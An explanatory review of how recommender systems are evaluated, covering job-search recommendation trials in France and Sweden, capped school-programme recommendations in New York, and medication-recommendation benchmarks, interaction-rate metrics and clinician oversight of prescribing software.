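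Le Barbanchon and colleagues estimate that recommendations raised people's employment in the jobs selected for them by about 2%. The additional applications alone would have raised it by 3.1%, but they succeeded less often than other applications, which reduced the gain by about 1 percentage point. Congestion reduced it by only about 0.05 points.

The congestion effect may have been small partly because each recommended vacancy received only about 2% more applications. The system had also excluded the most popular vacancies, and the employment effects were larger for less popular ones. A recommender that sent many more people to popular vacancies could cause much more congestion.

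### Spreading job seekers across French firms

In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) tested a system that took congestion into account from the start. They worked with La Bonne Boîte, a French public website that lists firms likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised a vacancy. In November and December 2019, they emailed 533,557 job seekers links to particular firms. Another 266,740 people formed the control group.

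The researchers chose the recommendations with a model that maximised total expected hires. It favoured firms with high predicted hiring and jobs close to the person's occupation. It also assumed that a firm's hires grow more slowly than its applications, so each further recommendation of the same firm was worth less. The model produced a probability of recommending each of about 40,000 firms to each nearby job seeker, and the researchers used these probabilities to draw the recommendations at random.

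| Found work within four months | Control group | Effect of emails (percentage points) | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any job | 19% | +0.08 | 0.42 |
| Short-term contract | 15% | +0.14 | 0.09 |
| Long-term contract | 4% | −0.07 | 0.16 |

The emails had no significant effect on whether people found a job. They may have increased short-term hiring by about 1% of its original level, but that result was significant only at the 10% level.

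The emails recommended firms where applications were more likely to succeed, but they changed behaviour very little. An application to a recommended firm had a 1 in 143 chance of success, compared with 1 in 386 for the average firm on the site. People applied to 7.3% of the recommended firms, compared with an estimated 6.2% had they not received the emails. Recommending a firm to someone raised their chance of being hired there by 18%, from a very low starting point.

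Job seekers also seemed to know little about their chances. Applications were more than three times as likely to succeed at firms with above-median predicted hiring as at the rest (0.95% against 0.28%). Yet people applied to 7.9% of the recommended firms in the first group and 6.3% in the second. This casts some doubt on Bied and colleagues' assumption that people know how likely an application is to succeed, and suggests that a recommender could help by directing people to firms where they have better chances.

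To measure congestion, Behaghel and colleagues randomly varied how often they recommended each firm. They recommended each firm in one group to about 41 people and each firm in the other to about 85. Applications to the first group succeeded 0.77% of the time and applications to the second 0.66%, a 13% drop that was significant only at the 10% level.

This estimate is probably too high. So few people acted on the emails that the second group of firms received only about 4% more applications than the first. Even if those firms had hired nobody extra, the success rate should have fallen by only about 4%. The result is consistent with some congestion but doesn't reliably measure how much.

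### Job quality, duration and displacement

Counting hires gives equal weight to a two-week contract and a permanent job. In the French email experiment, the estimated effect was positive for short-term contracts and negative for long-term ones. Both estimates could be due to chance, but the total number of hires could hide a harmful shift from permanent to temporary work. The researchers stopped following participants after four months, when France's first Covid-19 lockdown disrupted hiring, so the results do not show how long the jobs lasted.

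In the Swedish results, people who saw recommendations had earnings in a larger share of months, but their average monthly earnings did not rise significantly. Neither measure distinguishes one lasting job from several short ones, or shows whether the work was safe or suited the person.

Bied and colleagues' value index includes job quality only as it appears to someone deciding whether to apply. A misleading advertisement that attracts more applications would raise a vacancy's estimated value, even if everyone who took the job soon left. Records of how long people stayed could help correct this.

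Displacement is harder to measure because it affects people outside the treatment group. With 1,000 people in each group, moving two jobs from the control group to the treatment group would produce a gap of 0.4 percentage points, the same as in Sweden, without increasing the number of people in work.

The Swedish researchers also looked for displacement by comparing hiring across firms. Firms with a larger share of recommended vacancies did not hire significantly more people. That could mean the treatment group took jobs that others would have gotten, but the recommendations added so few applications that a real increase in hiring might have been too small to detect.

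The researchers also switched recommendations off for vacancies in half of a set of local labour markets outside Stockholm. In the other markets, vacancies that the site did not recommend received slightly fewer clicks and applications than vacancies in the markets without recommendations, but the differences were not significant. The firms that posted them did not employ significantly fewer people either. These results make large displacement effects less likely, but they do not directly measure whether job seekers in the control group lost work.

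The French email experiment's estimates of displacement were too imprecise to be useful. Its researchers cite a Danish study by Altmann and colleagues, which found considerable displacement when most job seekers in a local market received online advice. A small trial can therefore overstate what an employment service would achieve by recommending jobs to everyone.

### Crowding in New York's school match

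In New York City, eighth-grade students apply to high school by ranking programmes from more than 900 options. A central algorithm then assigns each student to at most one programme, using the students' rankings, the programmes' admission criteria and the number of places. The city tells applicants how likely each programme is to accept them, and a "High" rating means a chance of at least 99%.

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined what would happen if the city used these ratings to recommend programmes. The study focused on students from middle schools that sent few students to high-performing high schools. A programme counted as suitable if it was at a high-performing school within 45 minutes of the student's home and the student had a High rating for it.

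The researchers simulated recommendations with data from the 2024–25 admissions cycle. In the simplest version, about 11,400 students received recommendations for every suitable programme from a set of 56. The researchers assumed 20% of these students would add one recommended programme to the top of their list, then reran the assignment algorithm.

At seven of the 56 programmes, the acceptance rate for students with a High rating fell below 80%. If half the students followed a recommendation, the number of such programmes rose to 15. The ratings could have been accurate when the city calculated them, but so many students acted on them that they became wrong. A test on past admissions data would not have revealed the problem, because in that data the recommendations had not yet changed where students applied.

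Students with the fewest alternatives suffered most. When 20% of students followed a recommendation, only 51.6% of applicants with one suitable programme got into it. Among those with at least five suitable programmes, 91.3% got into the one they had added. Students who live near each other tend to have the same few options, so the recommendations sent many of them to the same programmes.

### Limiting how often each programme is recommended

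Chiang and colleagues' solution was to cap the number of students who could receive each recommendation. They simulated applications and admissions repeatedly, adjusting the caps until at least 80% of applicants with a High rating would get into each programme. They then allocated the recommendations by maximising

$$\sum_i \sqrt{k_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of programmes recommended to student $i$, without exceeding any programme's cap. The square root favours spreading recommendations across students. Giving two students one recommendation each scores $1 + 1 = 2$, while giving both recommendations to one student scores only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

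The table compares this method with the original recommendations and with a version that used the caps but maximised only the total number of recommendations. In each case, 20% of students followed a recommendation. The acceptance rate covers only students whose application to a recommended programme was considered, so it excludes those who got into a programme they had ranked higher.

| Method | Recommendations | Students who received any | Acceptance rate | Students placed in a recommended programme |
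|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps, spread across students | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The third method placed 9% more students than the first while making 39% fewer recommendations. The acceptance rate for students with only one suitable programme rose from 51.6% to 76.2%. An official who looked only at the overall acceptance rate would choose the second method, although it placed the fewest students.

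The results depend on how many students the researchers assume will follow the recommendations. If more do, the caps will be too high to prevent crowding, and if fewer do, the city will withhold recommendations that could have helped someone.

### The New York trial

The city tested the method during the 2025–26 admissions cycle. The researchers set cautious caps to try to keep acceptance rates at 95% or more even if 40% of students followed a recommendation. They emailed personalised lists to the families of 444 applicants. A control group of 822 applicants received only the city's usual messages, and the researchers worked out which programmes the system would have recommended to each of them.

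In the treatment group, 16.4% of applicants ranked at least one recommended programme, compared with 10.5% of the control group ($p = 0.011$). The share placed in such a programme was 5.6% in the treatment group and 3.3% in the control group, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.071$). No one in the treatment group was rejected by a recommended programme. Those who ranked one but did not go there had got into a programme they ranked higher.

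The trial is good evidence that personalised lists can change where students apply. It is weaker evidence that the caps prevent crowding, because only about 73 students in the treatment group ranked a recommended programme, and no group received recommendations without caps. The trial also included only 15 programmes, none in the Bronx, where many students in the simulation had just one suitable programme.

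The published results cover placement but not whether students did better at the recommended schools than they would have elsewhere. Chiang and colleagues defined high-performing schools by their graduation rates, college readiness and safety ratings. A school can score well on these measures partly because it admits students who were already doing well.

The trial also did not measure what happened to students who lost a place. More than half of the recommended programmes had more applications than places the year before, so some of the treatment group's additional places would probably have gone to other applicants. City officials might accept this, because they wanted to widen access for students from middle schools that rarely sent anyone to these programmes. To judge the full effect, they would also need to know where the displaced students went and how they fared.

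## Medication recommendations and the clinicians who check them

Crowding matters less in prescribing than in job search or school choice, because giving a drug to one patient rarely leaves too little for another. The main danger is to the individual, since a drug that helps most people can injure someone with kidney disease or an allergy. Researchers usually test medication recommenders on old hospital records, with one score for how closely the recommendations match past prescriptions and another for drug interactions. A dangerous prescription can still do well on both scores, which leaves the doctor or pharmacist to catch it.

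### Predicting what doctors prescribed

In the usual research task, a system receives the diagnosis and procedure codes from a patient's hospital visit, along with records of earlier visits, and predicts which drugs the doctors prescribed. Researchers often use MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, public databases of anonymised records from a Boston hospital.

The main score is the Jaccard index, which here divides the number of drugs in both the record and the recommendation by the number in either.

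Suppose a doctor prescribed drugs A, B and C, but D would have been better for this patient than C, and E would have been dangerous.

| Recommended drugs | Drugs in both sets | Drugs in either set | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| A, B, D | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A, B, E | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

The best recommendation gets the same score as the dangerous one. It also scores lower than leaving out the third drug, because D counts as an error and an omission doesn't add one. *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) acknowledges this problem in its own tests. Some choices also have several good answers. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of metoprolol and carvedilol, either of which can be acceptable for heart failure.

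*HiRef* (Chok, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a Jaccard index of 0.483 for its system on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.459 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The average visit in the data involved about 24 types of drug. If the system also recommended 24, that score would mean about 16 matched. The score does not show whether the other eight were harmless alternatives or serious mistakes.

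An average can also hide poor results for uncommon drugs. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) divides drugs into four groups by how often doctors prescribed them. On MIMIC-III, logistic regression had a Jaccard index of 0.55 for the most common group and 0.02 for the rarest. RETAIN, a neural network, had a slightly higher overall score (0.50 against 0.49) but a lower average score in each of the three less common groups. A hospital that chose RETAIN for its overall score might therefore get worse recommendations for patients who need uncommon drugs.

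Records of what happened after a prescription do not necessarily show whether it was right. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) looked at medication reviews by staff of Britain's National Health Service. Patients' medication changed within three months of 30.8% of the reviews that staff had coded as finding a problem, and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from the codes which patients had a problem, so an experienced clinician judged every case. This is a better standard than agreement with the codes, but the clinician saw the same information as the software, so both could miss an allergy that was omitted from a patient's record.

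### What the data leave out

Many benchmarks group individual drugs into broader classes, which makes the task easier and hides some differences that matter for safety. In *RES-MR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept 593 separate drugs from MIMIC-III, and their best Jaccard index was 0.28. Chok and colleagues used 131 classes, but their score is not directly comparable because the two groups also selected and processed the records differently.

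Chen and colleagues describe several details that the usual benchmarks leave out. The first three examples in this table come from their work.

| Missing detail | A mistake the score can hide |
|---|---|
| Dose and route | Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis at low doses by mouth, but is chemotherapy at high doses into a vein. |
| Kidney function | Heparin and enoxaparin share a class, but only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment. |
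| Allergies | Amoxicillin-clavulanate can treat pneumonia, but is unsuitable for someone allergic to penicillin. |
| Timing | A drug that was right on the first day may be wrong after the patient's condition changes. |
| Patient outcome | A prescription can match the record even if it made the patient worse. |

If a system recommends enoxaparin for a patient whose doctor chose heparin because of kidney failure, a benchmark that puts both drugs in the same class counts the recommendation as correct.

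The usual benchmarks combine all the drugs from a hospital stay into one list, which leaves out when each drug was given. In MIMIC-IV, Chen and colleagues found that the sets of drugs prescribed at different times during the same stay overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.054. Two drugs on the combined list may never have been in the patient's body together. The list also doesn't show whether a system would have recommended each drug when the patient needed it.

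RxEval, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, restores most of these details. Each of its 1,547 questions describes a patient's history, allergies and test results up to a given moment. A language model must pick the drugs, with doses and routes, that the doctor prescribed next from a list that also contains five wrong options. A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate and the rest debatable.

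The best of the 16 models tested on RxEval, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set of options in 46.1% of questions, though newer models may do better. RxEval seldom penalises an acceptable alternative, because the wrong options are wrong for that particular patient. But it treats the doctor's prescription as correct and does not measure what happened to the patient.

### What a low interaction rate can hide

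The usual safety score is the drug-interaction rate, the share of pairs of recommended drugs that appear on a list of harmful combinations. A set of $m$ drugs contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$\text{interaction rate} = \frac{\text{number of flagged pairs}}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

Many researchers take their list of drug interactions from TWOSIDES, a database of statistical associations between pairs of drugs and reported side effects. The version in *From Scores to Safe Sets* (2026) covers 151 drugs and flags 1,425 pairs, about one in eight of those possible.

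Fan and colleagues point out that a low rate shows only that a system avoided known risks. The database cannot include side effects that nobody has reported, and researchers often use only part of it. Fan and colleagues started with at most the 1,000 most frequent pairs, so their list could be missing a rare but deadly interaction.

The list also includes many combinations that doctors use. For this reason, Chok and colleagues left the interaction rate out of their main results. Their system's rate on MIMIC-III was 7.8%, but it fell to 0.02% when they ignored flagged pairs that also appeared in the prescriptions used for testing. Some of these pairs may be safe, or worth the risk if doctors monitor the patient. Others may be doctors' mistakes, which the lower rate also leaves out. Neither rate therefore measures how many of the recommendations were dangerous.

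Recommending unnecessary drugs can lower a system's interaction rate, the share of recommended drug pairs that interact dangerously. Suppose a system recommends five drugs and one of the ten pairs is dangerous, so the rate is 10%. If the system adds five drugs that the patient doesn't need and that interact with nothing, there are 45 pairs and the rate falls to 2.2%, even though the patient still gets the dangerous pair.

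Results from Li, Pan and Qi (2026), in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*, show how much the size of a prescription matters. They tested one recommender design on three hospital databases. These are the averages for patients who had received at least 11 types of drug at their previous visit:

| Database | Drug types recommended | Interaction rate | Flagged pairs per patient |
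|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 27.8 | 5.3% | 29.3 |
| NWICU | 15.7 | 10.8% | 14.0 |
| SICdb | 14.0 | 11.5% | 10.8 |

The database with the lowest rate had the most flagged pairs per patient, which shows why a rate should be reported with a count. The patients differed between hospitals, so the table does not show where the recommendations were safest.

An interaction rate also cannot detect a conflict between a drug and the patient. Wang and colleagues give the example of a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. If that is the only drug recommended, there are no pairs to check and the interaction rate is zero. A system that recommends nothing also scores zero, even if the patient urgently needs treatment.

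### Broader safety checks

Some newer benchmarks check for more than interactions between pairs of drugs. *MedConsultBench* (2026) counts only interactions above a chosen level of severity, and separately measures the share of recommended drugs that conflict with something about the patient, such as pregnancy or kidney failure.

*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) tests its system, SEMPA, against published prescribing rules, including the Beers criteria for people aged 65 and over. SEMPA made 61% fewer recommendations that were potentially inappropriate under those criteria than RETAIN did. It also recommended 34% more of the drugs that patients should receive under another set of rules, such as anticoagulants for some people with an irregular heartbeat. Checking for omissions improves the evaluation because a system can't pass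 by recommending very little. But RETAIN dates from 2016, so these results are weak evidence of how SEMPA compares with current systems.

Wang and colleagues try to set a separate risk limit for each patient, using the drugs the patient took before to estimate how much risk they can tolerate. This could fail patients whose earlier doctors prescribed carelessly, because a history of risky drugs would loosen the limit. The researchers also trained their system to respect these limits and then measured its safety against the same limits, so the test is not independent evidence that patients would be safer.

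### What trials of prescribing software measure

Software already used in clinics often does a narrower job than these research systems. It might warn a doctor writing a prescription about an interaction or an excessive dose, without choosing the whole set of drugs. It is therefore hard to judge whether such software works from results on MIMIC, or to judge a system that recommends complete prescriptions from a trial of warnings.

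Lampe, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, reviewed 32 studies of prescribing software in primary and long-term care. They sorted the outcomes into three kinds: process (such as alerts, doctors' responses and prescribing errors), harm (such as injuries caused by drugs, falls, hospital admissions and deaths) and cost (such as spending on drugs).

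Thirty-one studies measured process, 11 measured harm and three measured cost. No study measured all three, and 18 measured only process. Nine of the 15 studies with a process measure as their main outcome found a significant effect, compared with only one of the five whose main outcome was harm.

With so few studies, the gap between nine of 15 and one of five could easily be due to chance ($p \approx 0.30$ by Fisher's exact test), so it doesn't show that the software prevents errors without preventing harm. Harm is also rarer than prescribing errors, so a trial needs more patients to detect a change in it. One German trial in the review covered 3,904 patients at 359 practices over two years, with unplanned hospital admission or death as its main outcome. Half of the 32 studies had no randomised control group, so some of the positive results are uncertain too.

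Lampe and colleagues recommend measuring harm directly when possible and otherwise using prescribing errors as a substitute. They consider alerts and doctors' responses less suitable, because neither directly affects the patient. A clinic could report that its software produced thousands of alerts and that doctors followed most of them without knowing whether fewer patients were injured. The review did not cover hospital inpatients, whose treatment changes faster and who often take more drugs.

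### Whether clinicians catch the mistakes

Doctors can catch some errors that the benchmarks miss. They can ask about allergies, check the latest kidney results and decide whether a flagged combination is worth the risk. Chen and colleagues found that language models sometimes overlooked information stated in the patient's record, which a careful reader could notice.

Software can also catch prescribing errors that doctors miss. *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (2026), which describes a field experiment with prescribing doctors, gives the example of Dytor Plus and Telsar. Dytor Plus contains spironolactone, which can interact harmfully with the telmisartan in Telsar, but neither brand name indicates this.

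Too many warnings can make doctors less likely to heed them. The same paper cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which every additional 100 alerts raised doctors' override rate by 1%. A hospital that turned the researchers' interaction list into alerts could quickly produce that many alerts. A patient on 24 types of drug has 276 drug pairs, about 22 of which would trigger a warning at Chok and colleagues' rate of 7.8%. Nearly all of these warnings would concern combinations that other patients had received. The field experiment limited its intervention to the most severe interactions.

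Doctors are sometimes right to dismiss an alert, so the override rate, the share of alerts they dismiss, does not show how well they review advice. A better test would give doctors realistic cases in which the researchers know whether the advice is right, and have other doctors treat the same cases without the advice. The researchers could then count how often wrong advice led doctors to abandon a correct choice, and how often doctors dismissed a correct warning.

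Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, argue that human oversight can introduce errors. They cite a study of discrimination in which people who oversaw algorithmic decisions intervened correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals first. The three-page paper reports no experiment, and its examples come from education, social media and online shopping. It gives a reason to test oversight in medicine but doesn't estimate how often doctors fail at it.

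Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Doctors reject half of the wrong ones and 4% of the correct ones, so they stop 25 mistakes, let 25 through and reject 38 correct recommendations. Whether patients are better off depends on how dangerous the 25 stopped mistakes were and what the doctors prescribed in place of the 38. A hospital that counted only the 63 rejections could not tell whether patients were better off, because the same total could consist of ten wrong recommendations and 53 correct ones.

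Explanations might help doctors choose which recommendations to reject. Wang and colleagues' system writes out its reasoning so that a doctor can check it. To create training examples, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to explain prescriptions that doctors had already written. They scored the system's explanations by how close in meaning they were to reference explanations. This does not test whether the explanations help doctors find more mistakes. A fluent justification for the wrong drug could even make a doctor more likely to accept it.

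Kennedy and colleagues are particularly concerned about small failures that build on one another. In prescribing, this could happen through the medical record. In the earlier example, the system recommended A, B and the dangerous drug E, while the doctor would have prescribed A, B and C. If a busy doctor accepts the recommendation, the record will list A, B and E. The system's Jaccard index for that visit then rises from 0.50 to 1, and engineers who retrain the system on the new records will teach it to repeat the mistake.

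A hospital could look for this problem by asking doctors to write down their own choice before they see the recommendation. Independent specialists could then compare the two choices without knowing which came from the software, and researchers could follow what happened to the patients. This would take more of the doctors' time, so a hospital might do it only for a random sample of visits.
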